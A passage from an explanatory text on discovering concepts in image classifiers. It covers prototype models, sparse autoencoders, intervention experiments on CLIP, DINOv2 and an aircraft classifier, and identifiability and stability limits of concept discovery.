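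HU-MCD also depends on annotators indirectly, because SAM learned from outlines that people had drawn or approved. Grobrügge and colleagues credit this for the clarity of the concepts. But a network may rely on something that people wouldn't outline, such as a faint haze or the texture of camera noise, and SAM isn't trained to mark it as a region. The 1% threshold also excludes any cue smaller than a patch a tenth of the picture's width and height. HU-MCD can still reveal suspicious cues, such as the human hands among the concepts it found for "tailed frog".

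### Models that learn parts during training

One can also train a model that must classify images by parts it learns itself, instead of searching a finished network for concepts. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) introduced ProtoPNet, which learns a set of prototypes for each class, each a vector in the space of activations. Training requires class labels but no concept labels. The model finds the image position most similar to each prototype and scores the classes by a weighted sum of these similarities. During training, it repeatedly replaces every prototype with the activations of the nearest patch from a training image of the same class. The explanation can therefore show, for example, the head of a bird in a new image beside the training patch it resembles.

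BotCL, from *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (2023), is closer to a CBM. It learns a fixed number of concepts, each with a map of where it appears in the picture, and turns each map into a score close to 0 or 1. A linear classifier predicts the class from these scores. Since the concepts have no labels, other training terms are needed to make them meaningful. One makes the features a concept picks out more similar across pictures, and another makes the features of different concepts more distinct.

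Both models fix the missing-concept problem because the classifier can use only the parts it has learned, and the explanation covers all of them. But they can't explain a network that someone else has already trained, and the learned parts may not match what people would call a concept. Newen and colleagues tested PIP-Net, a later prototype model, on pictures of ambiguous animals they had designed to confuse a classifier. Its prototypes for "eagle" included both eagle feathers and cheetah fur, which look alike in these pictures but which a person would still tell apart.

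Locality also remains a problem, because a prototype that matches best at a bird's head may respond partly to the rest of the bird. The training patch shown with the prototype indicates only where the match occurred.

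## Discovering concepts with sparse autoencoders

ACE and CRAFT look for a modest number of concepts in one class at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that reconstructs a layer's activations using only a few of its many units, can learn one dictionary of concept vectors for all classes. The dictionary usually has more vectors than the layer has activations, sometimes 64 times as many. The argument for such a large dictionary depends on a hypothesis about how networks store information.

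### More concepts than units

A single unit often responds to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more concepts than it has units. Each concept has its own direction in the space of activations, and because there are more directions than dimensions, they can't all be at right angles to each other.

Suppose a layer has only two activations but represents three concepts:

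stripes = (1, 0), wing = (−0.5, 0.87), wheel = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each vector has length 1, and the angle between any two is 120°. The first activation responds to all three concepts and the second to wings and wheels, so neither unit represents a single concept. PCA can't separate the three concepts either, because its directions must be perpendicular and a plane can contain only two such directions.

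The concepts can still be read out if few of them occur together. One way is to compute the dot product of the activations with each concept's vector and set negative results to zero. A picture with only a wing then gives 0 for stripes, 1 for wing and 0 for wheel. A picture with stripes and a wing has the activations (0.5, 0.87), which give 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the right concepts at half strength. But if all three are present, their vectors cancel out to (0, 0) and none of the concepts can be recovered. A layer with hundreds of activations has room for many more nearly perpendicular directions, so the concepts interfere less with each other.

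Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list the conditions that SAEs take from this hypothesis: many more vectors than activations, vectors nearly at right angles to one another, and only a few vectors used for any one input. They point out that a dictionary can meet all three without matching anything a person would recognise. In their tests, the usual measures of an SAE's interpretability did not correlate with one another.

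### Encoder, decoder and sparsity penalty

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns the activations *x* into a longer list *z*, and the decoder rebuilds the activations from that list:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of *z* is a latent, and each latent has a column in W_dec, which is its vector in the dictionary. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

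loss = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ × (sum of the latents)

Without the penalty in the last term, the SAE could rebuild the activations without finding any concepts. It could use one latent for the positive part of each activation and another for the negative part, so 1,536 latents would be enough to copy any list of 768 activations exactly. The penalty discourages this, but it only works if the dictionary vectors have a fixed length. Otherwise, the SAE could lower the penalty by halving every latent and doubling every vector, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged. In *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) therefore rescale the vectors to length 1 after every training step.

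The penalty also makes the remaining latents too small. If a vector fits the activations with strength *a*, minimising (a − z)² + λz gives z = a − λ/2, or 0 if that is negative. With λ = 0.2, a strength of 0.08 becomes 0, as intended, but a strength of 1 becomes 0.9. A TopK SAE avoids this by dropping the penalty and instead keeping the *k* largest latents for each input and setting the others to zero, so the analyst knows in advance how many will be active. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, which lets some inputs use more latents than others.

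*Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares these designs on DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images without text or class labels. The TopK version recovered 96% of the variance in the activations with 32 active latents per input, while a version with the penalty recovered 93% with 29.

Limiting the number of active latents favours merging concepts that rarely appear apart, so an SAE may learn one "red triangle" latent instead of separate latents for red and triangle. Suppose red and triangle have perpendicular directions *r* and *t* of length 1, and a red triangle has the activations *r* + *t*. Two separate latents with a value of 1 each add 2 to the sum in the penalty. A single latent with the vector (*r* + *t*)/√2 reconstructs the same activations with a value of √2, or about 1.41. In a TopK SAE, merging the two leaves one more of the *k* active latents available for other concepts.

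*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) describes this merging as one of several known failures. Another is splitting, in which several latents share one concept. In a third, absorption, a general latent fails to activate on some instances of its concept because more specific latents cover them. For example, a dictionary might have latents for both "red" and "red triangle", with the "red" latent staying at zero whenever the red thing is a triangle. An analyst who inspected the "red" latent would then conclude that the network had not encoded the colour of red triangles.

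### One vector per image position

Chiaburu and colleagues note that most SAEs for vision models use one vector for the whole image. This makes small cues easy to lose. If a cue adds 1 to an activation at one of 49 image positions, it adds only about 0.02 to the average over the image, and leaving it out barely increases the SAE's reconstruction error. If the SAE gets each position as a separate input, the cue keeps its full size. Each input also contains fewer concepts than the whole image does, which fits the assumption that only a few concepts are present at a time.

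Training on positions also gives the SAE far more data. In the tests by Stevens and colleagues, DINOv2 divides each picture into a 16 × 16 grid, so one picture supplies 256 vectors. They trained each SAE on 100 million vectors. Because each vector comes from one position, the latents can be mapped to where they are active in a picture without any region labels.

But the activations at one position can still carry information from elsewhere in the image. In DINOv2, some patches of plain background have unusually large activations. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) trains a separate SAE on the 2.37% of patches with the largest activations. Because these patches show so little, looking at them is unlikely to reveal what an active latent represents.

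### Eight latents from an aircraft classifier

Sharma applied this approach to the classifier of 70 aircraft families, a ConvNeXt-Tiny network. Its last stage produces a 7 × 7 grid with 768 activations at each position, and the network then averages over the grid to calculate the class scores. Each photograph therefore supplies 49 vectors, so the 8,000 training photographs supply 392,000. The SAE has 8,192 latents and uses ReLU with a sparsity penalty.

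To interpret a latent, Sharma looked at the 50 positions, out of about 49,000 in the test photographs, where it was most active. He ranked the latents by their average activation at their own top 50 positions, inspected the top 100 latents and chose eight that looked interpretable and covered different parts of aircraft. The last two columns of the table give the average drop in the correct class's logit, the raw score that the network converts into a probability.

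| Latent | Main pattern | Most common family among the 50 positions | Drop after blurring 3 × 3 region | Drop after removing latent everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1420 | Flap track fairings | A330 (36%) | 5.846 | 0.012 |
| 1589 | Cockpits of old warplanes | DHC-1 (78%) | 4.765 | 0.081 |
| 2545 | Rear landing gear | Boeing 737 (100%) | 4.303 | 0.073 |
| 2817 | Rear landing gear strut | Dash 8 (100%) | 5.644 | 0.151 |
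| 3807 | Windows of business jets | Gulfstream (90%) | 4.221 | 0.038 |
| 3822 | Struts between biplane wings | DH-82 (98%) | 2.691 | 0.121 |
| 3892 | Areas near wing and engine | Boeing 747 (100%) | 4.629 | 0.237 |
| 6392 | Windows of airliners | Boeing 737 (78%) | 3.925 | 0.074 |

The SAE found the fairings under the wing, which a prepared concept list would probably omit. But none of the eight latents responds to only one concept. The one for fairings also responds to various parts of the fuselage, and the one for the 737's landing gear sometimes responds to the engines.

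Three of the latents reached their 50 highest values on a single aircraft family. A latent that responds to landing gear only on the Boeing 737 may represent the 737 more than its landing gear, much as LaBo's phrase about breeding in Greenland acted as another name for the Arctic tern. Images of landing gear on other airliners would help test this, because a latent that represents landing gear should respond to them almost as strongly.

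Sharma then blurred parts of the photographs. Blurring the patch where a latent was most active lowered the correct class's logit by 0.478 on average, compared with 0.080 for a random patch. Blurring the 3 × 3 region around that patch lowered the logit by 4.503, compared with 1.074 for a random region of the same size. The larger blur changed the predicted class in 22.0% of cases, compared with 4.5% for the random region. This rate varied widely between latents, at 54% for the fairings latent but only 4% for the latent for the 737's landing gear.

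The random regions can overlap the target, which makes the comparison conservative. If the peak isn't at the edge of the grid, 8 of the other 48 positions are its neighbours, and a 3 × 3 region around any of these includes the peak. But a random region may also show mostly sky. A region on another part of the aircraft would be a stricter control, because blurring almost any part of an aircraft could make it harder to identify.

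Blurring only the patch where the latent peaks lowered its activation there by 0.310, while blurring the 3 × 3 region lowered it by 1.578. Most of the evidence for the latent therefore seems to lie outside that patch, so the patch alone is a poor guide to the latent's meaning.

### Why removing a latent changes so little

Sharma's other test changed the latents instead of the photograph. He set a latent to zero, rebuilt the activations and ran the rest of the network on them, then compared the output with the output from activations rebuilt with no latent removed. Removing a latent only at its peak lowered the logit by 0.007 on average. Removing it at all 49 positions lowered the logit by 0.098, about one forty-sixth of the effect of the 3 × 3 blur, and never changed the prediction.

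The contrast is largest for the fairings. Blurring them lowered the logit by 5.846, while removing their latent everywhere lowered it by 0.012. From the blurring alone, one would probably have concluded that the classifier relies heavily on this latent.

Blurring has a larger effect partly because it removes everything in the region, while removing a latent leaves all the other evidence in place. The 3 × 3 region covers 18% of the picture and, around a fairing, includes the wing, the flaps and perhaps an engine or some paint. The blur also leaves a smooth area unlike anything in the training photographs, which may itself disrupt the network's output. If the effects of latents were additive, removing about 46 latents of average strength would match the blur.

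The network averages over the 49 grid positions, which further weakens the effect of removing a latent from only one. If removing a latent at full strength from every position would lower the logit by 0.343, removing it from one position would lower it by only 0.343/49 = 0.007.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many positions a latent is active at. After averaging, the effect of a small removal should be nearly proportional to the total amount removed. Removing a latent everywhere had 14 times the effect of removing it at its peak. Since no position has a higher value than the peak, the latent must be active at 14 or more of the 49 positions. For the biplane struts, the two effects are 0.121 and 0.006, which suggests at least 20 positions. These are only estimates, because the reported effects are rounded and the rest of the network isn't exactly linear, but they don't fit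 the idea of a latent that picks out one small part.

Sharma also removed random latents, which had almost no effect. This control is weak because a random latent is probably already at or near zero, so removing it changes little or nothing. Removing a different latent that is equally active in the same image would show whether the chosen latent matters more than others.

Sharma concludes that the latents help to find regions that matter to the classifier, but that individual latents are not decisive. It's hard to say more without knowing how sparse the SAE is, and he doesn't report how many latents are active at a position. He does report that the SAE recovers 99.78% of the variance in the activations. The TopK version in *Beyond SAEs* recovered 96% with 32 active latents. That was a different network, so the comparison is rough, but the higher figure could mean that hundreds of latents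 are active. If so, each would carry little evidence, and the SAE would hardly be simpler than the activations it describes. We can't infer the sparsity from the penalty's coefficient of 0.01, since its effect depends on the scale of the activations.

The study also covers only eight hand-picked latents from one SAE, trained on one layer of one classifier. Sharma suggests removing groups of related latents, which would test whether the evidence is spread across them.

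### Suppressing feathers and sand

Stevens and colleagues had earlier argued similarly that latents should be tested by changing them. They trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on a late layer of CLIP. They also trained a linear classifier that identifies CUB's bird species from CLIP's output with 79.9% accuracy. When a user selects part of a picture, such as a blue jay's wing, their interface shows the latents most active there, each with example patches from other images. If one latent's examples all show blue feathers, the user can lower that latent and see whether the predicted species changes.

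Lowering the "blue feathers" latent changed the answer from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. Lowering "yellow feathers" changed it from tropical kingbird to grey kingbird, which has a grey chest, and suppressing "black necklace" changed it from Canada warbler to Wilson's warbler, which lacks the necklace. General damage to the activations could also change the answer, but it would be less likely to lead to a species that lacks just the suppressed feature.

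Similar tests on DINOv2 used a linear layer that labels each patch of a scene. Lowering a "sand" latent at every position changed the labels of sandy patches to "earth, ground" and "water", and left the other labels mostly unchanged. Lowering a "car" latent removed all the cars from the labels, and also a van, so the latent may represent something broader than cars.

These are single pictures chosen to illustrate the method. Stevens and colleagues report no average effects, no control latents and no comparison with a simpler method such as a CAV or NMF. Their results don't contradict Sharma's. Two bird species may differ in little more than one colour, so a single latent can determine which one the model predicts. Sharma, by contrast, averaged over the photographs in which each latent was strongest, regardless of what other cues for the class they contained.

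The SAEs also found different latents in the two networks. One latent for CLIP responded to car accidents, crashed planes and cartoons of crashes. For DINOv2, Stevens and colleagues found latents for narrower visual patterns, such as crumpled metal, but none that covered accidents in every style. They suggest that CLIP learned to group such pictures because its training included text. An abstract concept can therefore appear in an SAE's dictionary only if the network has a direction for it.

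### Average effects in CLIP

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) measured effects across thousands of latents in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*. Their SAEs have 49,152 latents for CLIP's 768 activations, and they trained some with a penalty and others with TopK. With the penalty, 300 to 700 latents were typically active at each image position, compared with 20 to 50 for each word or word fragment in SAEs for the language model GPT-2. A description with 700 active latents is barely shorter than the 768 activations it replaces, and far longer than the 32 concepts that Ramaswamy and colleagues consider the limit for human readers.

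Joseph and colleagues raised one latent at a time to a very high value at every position and measured how CLIP's probabilities for 5,000 words changed. Their steerability score is the sum of the squared changes, so a latent that moves all the probability evenly onto *n* words scores about 1/n. In a sample of 12,000 latents from a late layer, 1,322 scored above 0.10, which corresponds to about ten words or fewer. About 100 moved all the probability to a single word. The score doesn't depend on whether the words are related, so a latent that promotes both "carrot" and "organization" would still score high.

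Single units of CLIP were about as likely as latents to pass the cut-off, but the SAE let the analyst reach more words. A quarter of the latents reached about 550 of the 5,000 words, while a quarter of the units reached about 50. However, there were 64 times as many latents as units and they reached only 11 times as many words, so each unit reached more words on average than each latent did.

Joseph and colleagues also tried to remove misleading cues. In CelebA, CLIP classified faces as male or female, and hair colour could mislead it. In Waterbirds, where birds are pasted onto photographs of land or water, CLIP classified the birds by type, and the background could mislead it. For each cue, they set to zero the latents that were more active in pictures with the cue than in pictures without it. They did the same with CLIP's own units as a baseline. The table gives accuracy in the group of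 pictures where CLIP did worst, using each method's best layer.

| | No change | Units removed | Latents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.8% | 78.9% | 81.1% |
| Waterbirds | 22.4% | 22.4% | 24.6% |

The latents did better than the units, but the gains were small. The CelebA percentages for this group change in steps of about 0.56 points, as they would in a group of 180 pictures, so the gain over the unchanged model is probably about six pictures. Joseph and colleagues also report the best of several SAEs for each layer, which favours the SAEs. When they allowed accuracy in the other groups to fall by up to 4%, accuracy in the worst group rose to 86.7% on CelebA and 36.6% on Waterbirds.

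Joseph and colleagues got a stronger result on pictures with a misleading word written on them, such as "tiger" on a photograph of something else. When they set 495 latents related to written text to zero, CLIP's accuracy on three sets of such pictures rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%, while its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell by 0.7 percentage points. An existing defence, which learns an extra token to place before the class name, reached 73%, 66% and 83% on the same sets. Using both together gave 73%, 67% and 88%.

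This large effect came from removing 495 latents rather than one, which is compatible with Sharma's suggestion that evidence is spread over groups of latents. But in all three tests, the researchers needed to know the cue in advance and have pictures with and without it to choose the latents. The SAE found its directions without labels, but the researchers needed labels to use them. An analyst who didn't suspect a problem with hair colour would have had to find the latent among 49,152.

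### Cues that nobody listed

Some studies of DINOv2 describe latents for concepts that a predefined list would probably not include. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) found one for the shadows of dogs among 16,000 dictionary vectors, and suggests that DINOv2 may use shadows to judge depth or three-dimensional shape. Pictures alone can't establish this, because a network may represent a shadow without using it.

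*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) examines which latents different tasks rely on in DINOv2, using a dictionary of 32,000. Finding the outlines of objects relies on latents that respond to boundaries, while estimating depth relies on three kinds of visual cue. Classification uses what the paper calls "Elsewhere" concepts, which are active everywhere except on the object being classified.

An "Elsewhere" latent would be easy to misread. In an image of a rabbit on a lawn, the latent's activation map would cover the lawn, and someone who looked only at the most active patches might name it "grass". Blurring those patches would test the importance of the lawn, because the rabbit would stay visible. An activation map shows where the network stores information, but the evidence for that information may be in another part of the image.

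The paper also questions the assumptions behind SAEs. It finds that DINOv2's representations are partly dense, meaning that they aren't made up of only a few active concepts at a time, and that the dictionary moves away from the ideal of nearly perpendicular vectors during training. It proposes that a concept may be a bounded region around a typical example, instead of a direction in which activations can grow without limit. If so, a single latent can capture only part of such a concept.

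Cues also change from layer to layer. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues analysed 6,600 latents from all layers of vision transformers and found a progression from simple patterns to objects and other meaningful categories. Some latents jointly represent curves or positions in the image. An SAE trained on one late layer, like Sharma's, would probably miss many simpler patterns.

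### Tests against human labels

Most of these studies show what SAEs can find without showing that a simpler method would have missed it. Chiaburu and colleagues cite a comparison of SAEs with PCA on a small language model. The SAE latents were less likely than the PCA directions to respond to several unrelated things, especially in earlier layers. This result may not hold for vision models.

Klotz and colleagues test SAEs for CLIP and DINOv2 in two steps, using labels only for the evaluation. They first look for the latents that match a labelled attribute, counting a latent as present in an image if its activation is above zero. Because an SAE may split an attribute between several latents, they add latents to a group one at a time until another no longer improves the F1 score. The attribute counts as present if any latent in the group is active.

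Suppose 100 pictures show a striped belly. One latent is active in 60 of them and another in 30 of the remaining 40, and neither is active in any other picture. The first latent alone has an F1 score of 0.75, and the two together have a score of 0.95. Grouping latents works here because each covers some of the striped bellies. Klotz and colleagues explain why groups are necessary with an example in which one latent represents stripes and another represents bellies, but a group containing both would count every bird with either feature.

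A good match may still come from a correlation, so the second step uses pairs of synthetic pictures that differ in one attribute but show the same species. Ordinary photographs of birds don't provide such pairs. If an edit changes a bird's belly from plain to striped, the latents for "striped belly" should switch on and those for "plain belly" should switch off. For each pair, a group of latents scores 1 if it responds in the right direction, 0 if it doesn't change and −1 if it responds in the wrong direction. If the "striped" group switched on in 40 of 100 pairs and off in 5, its average would be 0.35.

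Klotz and colleagues used untrained SAEs with random weights as a baseline. A larger dictionary has more latents, so even a random one can match some attributes by chance. To correct for this, they subtracted the untrained SAE's score from the trained SAE's score. Of the measures they tried, only their own two reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones.

Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to respond less correctly to the edited pictures. Some of the extra matches must therefore have depended on things that usually appear with the attribute. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, even though superposition seems to require very large ones.

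## Whether the discovered concepts are the only possible ones

Concept discovery uses no labelled examples, so a badly chosen set, such as only red triangles for "red", can't mix "triangle" into the "red" vector. Discovery can still produce the same mixture, because several different sets of concepts may reconstruct the activations equally well.

### Two crops with two answers

The earlier factorisation used four crops, one with only wheels, one with only windows and two with both. Suppose the analyst has only the two crops that contain both, with activations (1, 1, 3) and (0.5, 2, 3). The original concepts, wheel = (1, 0, 2) and window = (0, 1, 1), rebuild both crops exactly. The method can also rebuild them exactly by using the two crops as concepts A and B.

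| Crop | Weights (wheel, window) | Weights (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 3) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (0.5, 2, 3) | (0.5, 2) | (0, 1) |

Both answers fit the crops exactly without negative numbers, so NMF does not favor wheel and window over A and B. A method that rewards sparsity would choose A and B, which need only one weight per crop. Infinitely many answers in between also work, because any pair fits if one concept has at most as much window as wheel and the other has at least four times as much window as wheel.

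The choice affects the explanation. With the class weights for "bicycle" used earlier, (0.5, −1, 1), a unit of window adds nothing to the score, but a unit of B adds 0.25 − 2 + 3 = 1.25. Since B is mostly window, an analyst might well name it "window" and conclude that windows count towards "bicycle".

Crops that show only one cue rule out A and B. Rebuilding the wheel crop (2, 0, 4) would take 8/3 of A and −4/3 of B, and NMF doesn't allow negative weights. Wheel and window are the only pair that fits all four crops, apart from their order and scale. A purer "wheel" isn't possible either, because subtracting any window from (1, 0, 2) would make its second activation negative.

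More crops don't help if they all contain one to four times as much window as wheel, because A and B can reconstruct those too. Discovery therefore has the same problem that a CAV has when cues always occur together, such as the colour and shape of a red triangle.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can guarantee a disentangled representation from unlabelled pictures unless it makes assumptions about both the model and the data. They call a representation disentangled if changing one property of a picture, such as its colour, changes only one of the numbers that represent it.

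Two properties are enough to explain the argument. Suppose colour *c* and size *s* vary independently, each following the same bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Define two mixtures:

a = (c + s) / √2

b = (c − s) / √2

If colour and size are independent and follow the same bell curve, they can be mixed into two new numbers, *a* and *b*, that are also independent and follow that curve. A program that draws pictures from colour and size could therefore take *a* and *b* as its inputs instead and draw each picture just as often. A discovery method receives only the pictures, so it has to give the same answer for both programs. If that answer matches the inputs of one program, it mixes the inputs of the other. A person would choose colour and size, but nothing in the pictures favours them over *a* and *b*.

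Locatello and colleagues prove that infinitely many such alternatives exist for any two or more independent properties that vary continuously. In general, the alternatives are more complicated than the rotation above. They expect a similar result for dependent properties, which their proof doesn't cover. *Archetypal SAE* points out that the result also applies to sparse autoencoders. Requiring concepts to be directions in the activations excludes many of the alternatives, but not *a* and *b*, which are directions.

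The theorem is about methods that must work for any data. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that real images may have structure that a method can exploit. To test existing methods, they trained more than 12,000 autoencoders with six of them on seven datasets whose properties were known. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest.

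Measures that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, did not reliably identify the good models. When the researchers used labels on one dataset to choose a method and its settings, then applied them to another dataset, the result was at least as good as a randomly selected model in only 59.3% of trials. An extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), reached the same conclusion with over 14,000 models. The models were new autoencoders trained on simple pictures, so the percentages may not apply to concept discovery in an already trained classifier. But someone comparing two dictionaries with equal reconstruction error also can't use that error to tell which is better.

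### Assumptions that leave one answer

Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, ask what one must assume for a discovery method to recover the true concepts, apart from their order and scale. They assume that the network's activations are a linear mixture of these concepts, with as many concepts as activations. The table lists four further sets of assumptions, each of which leaves only one answer, and shows whether an analyst could check them without concept labels. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose values are statistically independent. Leemann and colleagues propose the last two methods in the table.

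| Method | What it assumes about the images and network | Could an analyst check it? |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | Concepts are uncorrelated, vary by different amounts and have perpendicular directions | Only the amounts of variation, since PCA returns uncorrelated, perpendicular directions for any data |
| ICA | Knowing one concept says nothing about the others, and at most one follows a bell curve | Partly: dependent results disprove it, but independent results may still be mixtures |
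| Disjoint mechanisms (DMA) | A small change in one concept alters pixels that no other concept alters | Partly: overlapping regions disprove it, but separate regions don't prove it |
| Independent mechanisms (IMA) | Concepts may alter the same pixels, but in patterns at right angles whose relative strength varies between pictures | Partly: as for DMA, though the analyst can measure the relative strengths |

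The first two methods fail when concepts occur together. Leemann and colleagues give the example of jack-o'-lanterns, which usually appear against a dark background, and describe a network that mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern.

DMA can tolerate correlations between concepts. Long beaks and red tails may go together across species, but lengthening a beak changes different pixels from recolouring a tail. DMA can't separate a bar's colour from its width, because both affect the same pixels. IMA separated them in a synthetic test where a single bar changed in colour, width and position.

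Another of their examples, a sky divided into a left and a right half, illustrates the condition on relative strength. Let (1, 0) be the effect of brightening the left half and (0, 1) the effect of brightening the right. The patterns "whole sky brighter", (1, 1), and "left brighter, right darker", (1, −1), are also at right angles, because their dot product is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, so IMA can't distinguish between the two pairs. If the left half has twice the effect in another picture, the mixtures become (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their dot product is 4 − 1 = 3, so they are no longer at right angles and IMA can rule them out.

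DMA and IMA also need what Leemann and colleagues call a faithful encoder. The network must preserve every concept and must not respond to image changes unrelated to the concepts. A classifier may well fail to preserve every concept, since it can discard the tail colour if the head is enough to identify the species. Testing whether an encoder is faithful requires images that differ in one known concept, which an analyst searching for unknown concepts doesn't have. The assumption that there are as many concepts as activations also excludes the typical SAE, whose dictionary has more entries than the layer has activations.

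In tests, the methods fell well short of fully recovering the true properties. Leemann and colleagues trained a small classifier on Shapes3D and scored the discovered concepts from 0 to 1, where 1 means that each concept predicts exactly one true property and vice versa. When the properties were independent, ICA scored 0.652 and DMA 0.369. When floor and background colour were strongly correlated, DMA scored 0.435 and ICA 0.409. The classes depended on only four of the six properties, so the network may not have preserved the other two.

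On CUB, the first concept DMA found ranged from black birds to white ones, which is easy to interpret. But CUB has no list of the properties that generated its photographs, so nobody can check whether DMA recovered them. Leemann and colleagues accept that most practical cases don't strictly meet their conditions.

Another approach is to collect more varied data. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) start with a general set of pictures and add sets filtered by concept, such as one with only dark red objects. They prove that about *n* + 2 datasets are enough to recover *n* concepts, up to order, scale and a constant shift. The filters can be imperfect.

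The proof assumes that concepts affect pixels in the same way in every dataset, which may not hold if the pictures come from different cameras. An analyst can partly check this by comparing the sources. The proof also assumes that two different sets of underlying properties never produce the same picture. Occlusion violates this assumption, since a bird whose tail is behind a branch looks the same whatever colour the tail is. An analyst can find such cases by looking at the pictures. Finally, the filters must differ enough. If every red thing is a triangle and every triangle is red, filtering for "red" and for "triangle" gives the same pictures.

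Someone also has to know a concept before filtering for it, so relying on this guarantee means giving up the main advantage of discovery. Rajendran and colleagues tested their approach on synthetic data and language models, not vision models.

### Agreement between training runs

If several dictionaries fit the activations, training again from a different random start may produce a different one. *Archetypal SAE* measures this by pairing the vectors of two dictionaries one to one so that their average cosine similarity is as high as possible. This average is the stability score, which is 1 if the dictionaries are identical apart from order.

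The researchers trained dictionaries of 2,000 concepts on DINOv2 in four runs that differed only in the random seed. Stability was 0.542 for TopK SAEs and 0.710 for SAEs with a sparsity penalty. They interpret a value near 0.5 as a first sign that half of the concepts remain and half are new. But the score would also be 0.54 if every concept vector were 57° away from its match in another run. Even 0.71 isn't reassuring, because the directions *a* and *b* in the colour-and-size example have the same similarity to colour and size.

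PCA isn't necessarily more stable. Its concepts changed the most between subsets of the pictures in the earlier comparison by Fel, Boutin and colleagues. The theorem for PCA requires concepts to vary by different amounts, which may explain this result. If two concepts vary by nearly the same amount, a slightly different set of pictures can rotate the directions PCA finds.

The largest comparisons of SAEs come from language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared only 30% of their latents. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than SAEs with a sparsity penalty, which was also true of SAEs trained on DINOv2.

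In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had a vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. This criterion is lenient, since a vector that mixes two perpendicular concepts equally has a similarity of 0.707 to each and would count as a match for both.

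The unstable latents occupied much the same subspace in each run, so they were not simply noise. The runs seem to have divided one region of the activations along different axes, as one would expect if a rotated set of vectors fits as well as the original. Each unstable latent also mattered little. Removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because they are active less often, still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

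### Splitting and merging with dictionary size

The analyst must also choose the size of the dictionary, which can change what the latents mean. Suppose a layer represents three colours and three shapes with six perpendicular unit vectors. Each picture has one colour and one shape, and all nine combinations are equally common.

| Latents available | A dictionary that fits | Active latents per picture | Squared error |
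|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Each colour, blended with the average shape | 1 | 0.67 |
| 6 | Three colours and three shapes | 2 | 0 |
| 9 | Nine combinations, such as "red triangle" | 1 | 0 |

With three latents, the "red" latent also includes a third of each shape. A dictionary of the three shapes, each blended with the average colour, would have the same error, so which one the SAE learns could depend on its random start. With nine latents, the sparsity rule favours combinations such as the earlier "red triangle". Three latents then respond to red things, but none represents red in general. Only the dictionary of six latents matches the list a person would write, and the analyst cannot know that six is the right number.

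Gerasimov and colleagues cite similar findings for trained SAEs. Leask and colleagues (2025) found that latents vary with dictionary size and can be merged across dictionaries. They argue that latents are not canonical units of analysis. Bhalla and colleagues (2026) argue that a concept with several dimensions can have several valid sets of latents, so we should expect runs to differ.

*Archetypal SAE* measures how closely the best-matching vector in a dictionary matches each class's weights in the final layer, using dictionaries of 512 to 32,000 vectors. For one vision transformer with TopK SAEs, the average similarity rose from 0.13 to 0.29 as the dictionary grew. This could mean that larger dictionaries contain more latents for whole classes, but having more vectors to choose from also improves the best match. For a ConvNeXt network, the similarity stayed at about 0.17 at every size.

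### Tying the dictionary to real activations

The dictionary vectors of an ordinary SAE can point in any direction, including directions where the network produces no activations. In an archetypal SAE, each dictionary vector must be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. For example, weighting the activations (2, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 1) by 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 gives the dictionary vector (1.25, 1.25).

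ImageNet supplies over 250 million activation vectors for DINOv2, too many to average directly. K-means therefore reduces them to 32,000 centres, which stay fixed while the SAE learns the weights. A relaxed version, RA-SAE, adds a small correction of limited length to each average. The table compares it with the TopK SAE on DINOv2.

| Measure | TopK SAE | RA-SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Stability between runs | 0.542 | 0.927 |
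| Variance recovered | 89.5% | 89.3% |
| Average distance to the nearest real activation (1 − cosine similarity) | 0.551 | 0.060 |
| Unused vectors | 0% | 2% |
| Highest similarity between two vectors in the dictionary | 0.728 | 0.973 |
| Stable rank | 141.6 | 5.89 |

RA-SAE is far more stable than the TopK SAE and rebuilds the activations almost as well, but its dictionary is less varied. Its stable rank, the total squared length of the dictionary vectors divided by the part along their main common direction, is 5.89. That direction therefore accounts for 17% of the total in RA-SAE, compared with 0.7% in the TopK SAE. The paper presents the low rank as useful structure, but also describes high similarity between vectors as a possible sign of near-duplicate concepts.

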